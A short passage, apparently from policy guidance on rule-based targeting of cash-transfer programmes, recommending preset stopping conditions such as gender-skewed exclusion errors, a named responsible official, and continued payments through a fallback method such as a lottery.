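6. Set the conditions for stopping before launch, and name the official who must act on them. A programme might suspend the rule if the yearly sample shows that it misses poor female-headed households at least 10 points more often than male-headed ones, if a data source fails, or if reviewers overturn more than a set share of decisions. Stopping the rule should not stop the payments. Current recipients should continue to receive them while the programme returns to a method chosen in advance, such as a lottery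 among applicants in the poorest villages.
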